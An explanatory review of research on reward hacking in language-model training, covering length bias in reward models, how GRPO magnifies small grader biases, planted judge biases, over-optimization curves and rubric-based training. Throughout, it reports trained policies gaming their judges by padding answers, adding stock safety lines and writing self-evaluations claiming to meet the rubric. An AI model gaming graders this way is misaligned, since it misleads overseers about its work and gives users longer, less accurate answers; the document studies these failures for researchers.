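### Tracing the growth to the reward model

To test the reward models, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each group. The correlations averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Comparing answers to the same prompt matters because a difficult question may call for a longer answer than an easy one.

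The preference data favored longer answers much less strongly. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The WebGPT reward model was right only 61.5% of the time, less than six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

The researchers then changed the training data in three ways. The first, balancing, removed pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one at every size of length gap. The second, truncation, kept about half the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model was least confident. The third, augmentation, added pairs in which an answer to the question asked, even one that raters had rejected, ranked above a good answer to a different question. Each cell below gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, then the correlation between its scores and length.

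| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Truncated | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Augmented | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but the resulting reward model was barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation, perhaps because longer replies there also tend to show other signs of helpfulness. Only augmentation weakened the correlation on all three tasks without lowering accuracy.

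The one clear success was on Stack. A policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary policy. The judges' preference for length can't explain this result, because it favored the ordinary policy. A reward model can evidently learn something better than length when the data contain it. On RLCD, however, the policy trained with balanced data won only 44% of comparisons.

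To see why the reward models relied so heavily on length, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes over the data and tracked how far each preferred answer outscored its rival. The gap stayed near zero for most pairs, so the models were learning little from them. The longer answer was preferred in the overwhelming majority of pairs that the models got confidently right, while the shorter answer was preferred in most of those they got confidently wrong. On this account, a modest preference for longer answers in the data becomes a strong correlation between length and reward because length is one of the few patterns that the models can learn easily.

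A reward model for harmlessness supports the same conclusion. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, plausibly because refusals are short and harmless. Training a policy with it did not lengthen answers, so reinforcement learning evidently does not inherently favor long text. Answers did get longer under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They reached 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

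### How far the findings extend to later models

The shares of 2.0%, 53.4% and 27.2% come from one 7B model and three public datasets. Singhal and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for larger closed models, whose developers had more extensive preference data. They also trained reward models based on the 13B version of Llama 2, but accuracy improved only slightly. This suggests the data were a greater obstacle than model size, at least between 7B and 13B.

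In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had already found a different result with better human data. After they adjusted for length, people still preferred their 6.7B model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than without the adjustment. They had trained their raters closely and worked with summaries of a few dozen tokens, which left less room for padding. In a later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters judged how well each summary used its length budget, and length had no significant effect on their ratings.

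Answers still grew longer in some larger projects. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that answers grew by 110 tokens under DPO and 75 under PPO, yet GPT-4 rated the PPO model higher. A 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues still describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. It also cites evidence of length bias in process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately.

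However, not all newer reward models favor longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the correct solution to school mathematics problems. An older one, based on DeBERTa, succeeded 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, AllenAI's Llama 8B model, succeeded 81.2% of the time with concise solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones. A policy trained on that reward model might learn to write too little on such problems. The test didn't cover open-ended questions like those in WebGPT, where extra detail is harder to dismiss as padding.

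*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores an answer by how well a model can reconstruct the original instruction from it, so off-topic text lowers the reward. Policies trained with GRPO on this reward improved on benchmarks with checkable answers, and their answers did not get correspondingly longer.

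## How does a small preference in the grader become a habit of the trained model?

Singhal and colleagues found with WebGPT that a policy can learn to pad its answers even when the preference data favors long answers only slightly. For this to happen, the policy must sometimes produce the favored feature, because training can only reinforce text that the policy writes. The grader must then score answers with the feature above other answers to the same prompt. Finally, the update must make the feature more common, which gives the grader more examples to reward in the next batch.

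### One update, step by step

GRPO converts the scores of a group into advantages. An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the formula

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread.

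Suppose the policy writes eight equally good answers to a prompt. Two of them present their points as a list under headings, and the grader gives these two a bonus of $b$. The average reward is then $b/4$ above that of a plain answer, so each list answer is $3b/4$ above the average and each plain answer $b/4$ below it. The sample standard deviation is

$$s_r = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(3b/4)^2 + 6\,(b/4)^2}{7}} \approx 0.463\,b.$$

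Each list answer gets an advantage of $0.75b/0.463b \approx 1.62$, and each plain answer gets about −0.54. The bonus cancels out, so a bonus of 0.01 has the same effect as a bonus of 0.5.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives a formal proof for a related case, in which several failed attempts at a task differ only in an added reward term. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images. Dividing by the small standard deviation of these scores magnifies the tiny gaps between them into what the paper calls an "illusory advantage."

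The update reinforces everything in the two list answers, including their content. Useful content differs from prompt to prompt, but headings and lists can appear in answers to almost any question, so their reinforcement adds up across the training set. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and so satisfies a "well-organized" criterion on every prompt, whatever the content.

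As lists become more common, the advantages change. The table still assumes equal quality.

| List answers in a group of eight | Advantage of each list answer | Advantage of each plain answer | Sum of positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 3.74 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 | 3.24 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 | 2.47 |

If no answer in a group contains a list, the group's rewards have no spread and the policy learns nothing about lists from it. When 2% of the policy's answers contain a list, only about 15% of groups include one. At 10% the figure is 57%, and at 25% it is 90%. The habit therefore grows slowly at first and then faster. When nearly every answer has a list, a plain answer gets a strongly negative advantage. Once every answer has a list, they all get the same bonus, so it no longer affects the comparison, and the reward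 does not push the policy back toward plain answers.

### How differences in quality dilute the bonus

Answers to a real prompt usually differ in quality. In the next example, quality varies among both the list answers and the plain ones, but the two sets are equally good on average. The grader adds a bonus of 0.1 to the score of each list answer.

| | Six plain answers | Two list answers |
|---|---|---|
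| Quality | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| Reward | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Advantage | −1.62, −0.90, −0.18, −0.18, 0.54, 1.26 | −0.18, 1.26 |

The list answers now have an average advantage of 0.54 instead of 1.62. One of them even has a negative advantage, because the bonus doesn't fully make up for its lower quality. The size of the bonus also matters again. If $s_q$ is the standard deviation of quality in the group, the gap between the average advantages of list and plain answers is

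$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{s_q^2 + \tfrac{3}{14}b^2}}.$$

This gap is 2.16 for a bonus of any size when all the answers are equally good. In the example it is 0.72, and with a bonus of 0.01 it would be only 0.08. Random errors in the judge's scores weaken the bonus's effect in the same way.

When list answers are as good on average as plain ones, dilution slows the drift toward lists but doesn't reverse it. A grader's bias has the most influence on prompts where the policy's answers are about equally good.

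Some developers use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Each list answer in the equal-quality group then has an advantage of $0.75b$, so a tiny bonus has only a tiny effect. According to *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026), this change can prevent training from collapsing when an added reward term is the only difference within a group. The paper also notes that the researchers who introduced Dr. GRPO found a flaw in GRPO that lengthens answers, especially incorrect ones. Longer answers after GRPO training therefore don't prove that the grader favors length.

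### A judge with a planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested the mechanism by planting biases in the reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following prompts from the VerInstruct dataset and medical questions from HealthBench. A larger Qwen model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. It also checked for one chosen feature, which added 0.5 to the reward if present. The researchers used the rubric score alone as the clean score. When two of them graded a sample of answers, their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average.

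They planted four biases, one per run:

- The lexical bias rewarded particular words or phrases, such as a closing "feel free" on HealthBench.
- The tone bias rewarded blessings and similar warm closing remarks.
- The self-praise bias rewarded comments on how well the answer met the request.
- The format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure. An ordinary numbered list of three items did not count.

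The researchers tested each bias on both datasets, and the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In those six, the reward kept rising while the clean score leveled off or fell. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a set threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

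| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Range over all thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |

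The odds ratio measures whether a feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues took the answers from the first 60 steps and counted those with a clean score above 0.5 as successful. They divided the odds of the feature appearing in a successful answer by the odds of it appearing in an unsuccessful one. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful answers had the feature, the ratio would be $(0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9) = 2.25$. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

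Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio was associated with an earlier onset. The researchers suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, while the low scores of poor answers counteract the reward for a feature found mostly in them. In GRPO, list answers that are also better than average gain from both their quality and the grader's bonus for lists.

The evidence for this explanation is thin because it rests on six runs of one small model. Wang, Hao and colleagues report that the relationship also held when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, but their figures don't fully support this. At both bonus sizes, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet its onset was more than 180 steps later. The two biases were tested on different tasks, so some other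 difference between the tasks or features may have mattered more.

The size of the bonus affected when exploitation started more than how fast it spread. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, exploitation began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. The share of answers with the feature then rose from 20% to 60% in 29, 18 and 20 steps, respectively. The format bias spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% at every bonus size, perhaps because the required structure was hard for the model to write. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for it directly, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. Most chat models write ordinary headings and bullet points easily, so this result doesn't suggest that those would spread slowly.

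The policy did not exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. In both runs, the reward and the clean score stayed close together. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to come across the bonus often enough, and that longer training might have led to exploitation.

A bonus of 0.5 is half the range of the rubric score and probably much larger than most natural biases. The yes-or-no bonus is also simpler than the mix of preferences in a real judge. The experiments show that a fixed bias can produce a habit, but we can't use their onset steps to predict when a habit would appear with an ordinary judge.

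### What the planted biases cost

Exploitation lowered scores on tests close to the training task. Models trained on VerInstruct were tested on IFBench, which uses instructions that can be checked for compliance, and models trained on HealthBench were tested on HealthBench itself. The researchers also ran Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a model judge compares pairs of answers.

| Bias in the training judge | IFBench, after VerInstruct | Arena-Hard, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench | Arena-Hard, after HealthBench |
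|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| None planted | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Lexical | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Tone | – | – | 43.2 | 10.7 |

All three planted biases on VerInstruct left the model worse at following instructions than before training. The model trained with the self-praise bias scored 9.6 points lower on IFBench than the one trained without a planted bias, but 2.0 points higher on Arena-Hard. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may itself favor the patterns the policies had learned. If the judge gives answers credit for claiming to have met every requirement, that credit would make up for the lost quality.

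The small losses on Arena-Hard may have other causes. All the scores are near 10, which leaves little room to fall, and the questions may not depend much on the skills that training damaged. The model trained on VerInstruct without a planted bias also lost 1.8 points on Arena-Hard. Whatever the cause, a more specific test seems harder to game. HealthBench, which scores open-ended answers against detailed medical rubrics, showed a loss for every exploited bias.

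Exploitation was also hard to spot without comparing answers from different points in training. A monitoring model that examined a few answers from each of 16 training steps, one step at a time, missed the exploitation in three of the six exploited runs. An agent that could compare early answers with late ones detected it in all six. The agent's estimate of when exploitation began was within the range in the table for four runs and at most six steps outside it for the other two.

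### Why some flaws are exploited before others

A policy may exploit one of a judge's flaws but not another. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their judges checked mathematical answers, so the flaws were worthless answers that a judge wrongly accepted, not habits of prose style. For each flaw, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in only 6 of the 12. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where few other answers earned a reward, so an accepted flaw had a large advantage. The policy was a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it produced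 these flaws so rarely that the researchers had to add them to its fine-tuning data.

Stylistic features need no such help, because a chat model already writes lists, bold type and extra sentences before reinforcement learning starts. If a similar product applies to style, a mild preference for a common feature could shape a policy sooner than a strong preference for a rare one. An audit of the judge alone would miss this because it can't show how often the policy will produce each feature.

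### Over-optimization curves

In the equal-quality example, the drift toward lists does not lower quality. Longer runs, however, often lead to over-optimization, in which quality eventually falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then trained policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

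The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described its path in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much the proxy helps early on, and $\beta$ how quickly its errors reduce the gain. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. By this formula, a policy that moves about 2.7 times as far as the peak loses the entire gain. The researchers also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. The curve for this method was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

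Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more preference data also helped. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same path without improving the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the policy moves outside the range of answers on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to keep rewarding length even after extra text stops helping. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Under their assumptions about its distribution, independent noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but would never make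 it decline.

The gold model is also a limitation of the study. If it favored long answers itself, the curves would count that preference as quality.

A later survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues reports over-optimization in direct preference optimization as well. It also reports that graders that write out their reasoning before giving a score did better than answer-only graders on validation tests, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when they were used to train a policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues' law does not specify how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which a developer would need to know to choose a stopping point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions against fitting one law to all these studies, because their tasks, evaluators and measures differ.

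Yang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a model judge that scored answers against rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a reference judge on a separate medical benchmark. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. With science prompts, the reference score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

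A bias in the reference judge could cause such a fall if it affected some answers more than others. For example, if the judge penalizes padding, as the 2026 judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues did, its average score will fall as the policy pads more, even if the content stays equally good. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias could not cause the fall because it would shift the whole curve by a constant, but this holds only for a bias that affects every answer equally. Still, the answers suggest that much of the decline reflected worse quality. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on the science prompts every one reached the length limit.

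## Do stronger judges and written rubrics prevent padding?

A stronger judge makes fewer errors for a policy to exploit, and a rubric has the judge check specific points instead of forming a general impression. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested both safeguards together in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The stronger judge greatly reduced the exploitation of grading errors, but the policy's medical answers still became nearly three times as long, and judges that did not see the rubric usually preferred the answers from before training.

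### A weak judge and a strong one

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in two pairs of runs, one on 12,519 medical prompts and the other on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics written by language models. The runs in each pair differed only in the judge. One used GPT-4o mini as the weak judge, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the strong judge.

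A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results. All the judges used the same rubrics and instructions. The weak judge's errors were mostly lenient, which is the only kind of error a policy can exploit. In science, it wrongly credited 20% of the criteria and wrongly withheld credit on 4%.

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. The researchers looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge counted as met now but not at the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of new credits that all three reference judges rejected:

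$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits it, and $J_k$ is 1 if every judge on the reference panel rejects it. If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. A credit is left out of the numerator if even one reference judge accepts it, so the measure is conservative as long as the panel is reliable.

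| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Growth in answer length | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

The rate can rise even if the policy doesn't exploit more errors. For example, if one check finds 60 genuine new credits and 40 false ones, and a later check finds 20 genuine and 40 false, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. Either way, most of the new credits the weak judge gave late in training were wrong by the panel's standard.

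HealthBench scores support the panel's view. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that level. Using a larger policy did not prevent exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14B and 32B models, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

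The researchers then sorted 53,447 false credits from the four main runs by type. In 36%, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a requirement. In 35%, it inferred something the answer did not state. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the exact claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often. These errors favor padding because an answer that touches on many topics gives a lenient judge more to credit.

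Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it did not show when to stop training.

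### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

Models can also pad their answers with text aimed at the judge. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used rubric rewards to train Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, to follow complex instructions. According to Mahmoud and colleagues' summary, the trained models produced long evaluations of their own answers, which misled the judge. This resembles the self-praise bias that Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately planted in their judge, but here the bias was unintended.

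He et al. fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts and added criteria against reward hacking. Their complete method raised the model's score by 6.7 points on a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with human-written prompts and rubrics. A rubric can evidently produce real gains when its criteria are requirements the user stated, such as a word limit or a format.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar problem. As training went on, the model increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation. After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers, though a flagged answer could still deserve its marks. By then the average rubric score was 0.83, and on 41% of prompts all eight answers in the group had full marks. The rubric gives GRPO no training signal on those prompts, even if some of the eight answers are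 much better than others.

### GPT-5 as the training judge

In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training with GPT-5, a stronger judge than GPT-4o mini, also lengthened answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. In one set of runs, GPT-5 scored every answer. In the others, at least part of the reward came from fixed rules, such as whether the final number was correct or the program passed its tests. They report that answers were 30% longer in the GPT-5 runs than in the others.

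The average lengths in the paper show even larger gaps. Answers from the GPT-5 runs were 43% longer for Llama and 48% longer for Qwen than those from RLAR, a system that chooses or writes a suitable reward for each prompt. They were more than twice as long as answers from runs with hand-picked rewards, partly because those rewards shortened answers, by half in Llama's case. The starting models are a better baseline for the judge's own effect. Compared with them, the GPT-5 runs lengthened answers by 33% for Llama and 37% for Qwen.

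Some of that extra length may have been useful, but it did not bring a larger gain in grade-school mathematics. Qwen's accuracy rose from 32% to 92% under the GPT-5 judge, and it rose just as much under the other two kinds of reward, which produced shorter answers. The GPT-5 runs scored highest in conversation, but GPT-5 was also the evaluator. Llama's answers became shorter under all four of the smaller trained graders that Feng and colleagues tested.

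### Judging with and without the rubric

Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly would reward only what the rubric asks for. To see what the rubric leaves out, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy from the strong-judge run with the starting model on 500 prompts. The three reference judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

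On 432 prompts, judging with a rubric and judging without one each produced a majority for one answer. The two majorities disagreed on 312 of these prompts, and in 304 of those disagreements the majority using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer. The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Rating without the rubric | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
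| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The overall rating still fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. In a comparison of all four runs, which gives a slightly smaller loss for this run, the rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

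The loss was also much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the strong-judge medical policy's answers became only 1.7 times as long and their overall rating fell by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker pattern to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but neither the training nor the rubric-free ratings used those rubrics. The difference in length and ratings more likely comes from the questions.

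### How a rubric rewards additions

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics specify in great detail what an answer should include but contain little about what it should leave out. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. The rest fitted neither group.

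| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety advice | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No incorrect claims | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

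Safety advice improved most, plausibly because one stock sentence about seeing a doctor can satisfy the criterion for almost any medical question. Style criteria improved much less, so most of the gain came from added content rather than formatting.

An invented rubric shows the incentive. Suppose that a user asks why running in hot weather causes headaches, and the judge adds up these marks:

| Criterion | Weight |
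|---|---|
| Names dehydration as a likely cause | 6 |
| Advises drinking before and during the run | 4 |
| Lists three warning signs that need medical care | 3 |
| Recommends seeing a doctor if the headaches continue | 3 |
| Mentions the loss of salt through sweat | 2 |
| Contains no incorrect medical statement | 2 |

A short, accurate answer that names dehydration and advises drinking earns $6+4+2=12$ of the 20 marks, or 0.60. Adding "See a doctor if this keeps happening" raises the score to 0.75. A further sentence about the history of the marathon meets no criterion, and the score stays at 0.75. Under the first five criteria, an added sentence can lower the score only if it contradicts something the answer already says.

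Only the last criterion penalizes additions, and the penalty is weak. Suppose the policy adds a sentence with three correct warning signs and one false statement. The answer gains 3 marks and loses 2, for a score of 0.80. Further false statements don't lower the score, because the criterion deducts the 2 marks only once.

Much as this example suggests, the medical answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training, so that differences in difficulty between prompts could not distort the result. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to meeting absence-based criteria.

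Answers that met more presence-based criteria also made more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect did not change (−0.01). The judges' scale for factual correctness counted errors, so that one or two minor errors earned a 5 and five or more earned a 1. If a tenth of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and an answer with 50 has five. The policy could therefore get a lower rating for factual correctness just by writing more, without becoming less reliable on any single claim, though readers would still encounter more false statements.

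### Testing the explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Training made answers longer and made them meet more presence-based criteria, but neither change proves that the balance of the rubric caused the loss of quality. They also trained only once for each combination of subject and judge, so chance differences between runs could have affected the comparison. They suggest testing the cause directly by changing the rubric's weights or adding negative criteria.

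*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran that test with the same policy model and medical prompts, using a newer Qwen model as the training judge. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained policy with the starting model without seeing a rubric.

| Reward in training | Average characters | Rubric coverage | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2,432 | 22.6% | – |
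| Standard rubric | 9,195 | 35.7% | 3.1% |
| Two general criteria added, for necessity and accuracy | 8,457 | 37.6% | 4.3% |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 9,106 | 36.4% | 8.5% |
| Check of every sentence | 3,533 | 32.5% | 68.0% |

The standard rubric again produced long answers that lost nearly every comparison, so the original result was not limited to one run. Neither of the two obvious fixes helped much. One added a criterion that every part of the answer be necessary, "with nothing repeated, padded, tangential, or included only to sound thorough," but the policy still wrote answers more than three times as long as the starting model's.

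GRPO may explain this failure. RubricHub's medical rubrics average about 26 criteria per prompt, so two more add little to the total score. And an answer with one needless sentence gets the same verdict as an answer with thirty, so the new criterion can't distinguish between the answers in a group if they all contain some padding.

The reward that worked is the harmonic mean of rubric coverage and precision, where precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Suppose an answer covers 60% of the rubric and 6 of its 10 sentences qualify. Its reward is 0.60. If ten more sentences raise coverage to 70% but only one of them qualifies, precision falls to 7 in 20 and the reward drops to 0.47. Removing a single needless sentence now raises the reward slightly, so answers in the same group can receive different rewards. The results from Ryu and colleagues thus support the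 idea that the missing penalty for additions matters, but not the idea that rebalancing the weights is enough.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies the weighted sum itself as another part of the cause. It first measured the incentive without training, by editing the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer can therefore lose its main advice and still score higher if it adds a few relevant terms.

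The paper then trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward. It measured quality with HealthBench criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training. Many of these criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient. With the usual weighted sum as the reward, rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

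Scoring the same criteria as a whole, instead of adding up separate marks, raised the physician score from 26.0 to 36.7. Grouping the criteria, and giving a group's marks only to answers that met every criterion in it, raised the score to 34.9. Changing the weights lowered it slightly to 25.3. The criteria's wording stayed the same, so the method of adding marks must account for part of the damage. But even the best of these scores was far below the starting model's 54.1, so more than half of the damage remained.

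Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42% but left the physician score at 27.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that length is not the cause. The test does show that a policy under a tighter limit can keep the easy additions and still omit the main decision. But it doesn't show what would happen at the starting model's length, because the shortened answers were still more than twice that long.

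Other work changes the rubrics. Yang and colleagues randomly drop criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

### How much depends on the reference judges

Every quality score in these experiments comes from a language model, but Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect, giving equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81. The strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

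By that test, the panel was no closer to the experts than the strong judge was. When the two disagreed, the panel may have been wrong, so some of the 15 to 28% of new credits it rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved. The experts checked only verdicts on individual criteria. Nobody asked them which whole answer they preferred without a rubric, so no human checked the 78.4% preference for the starting model.

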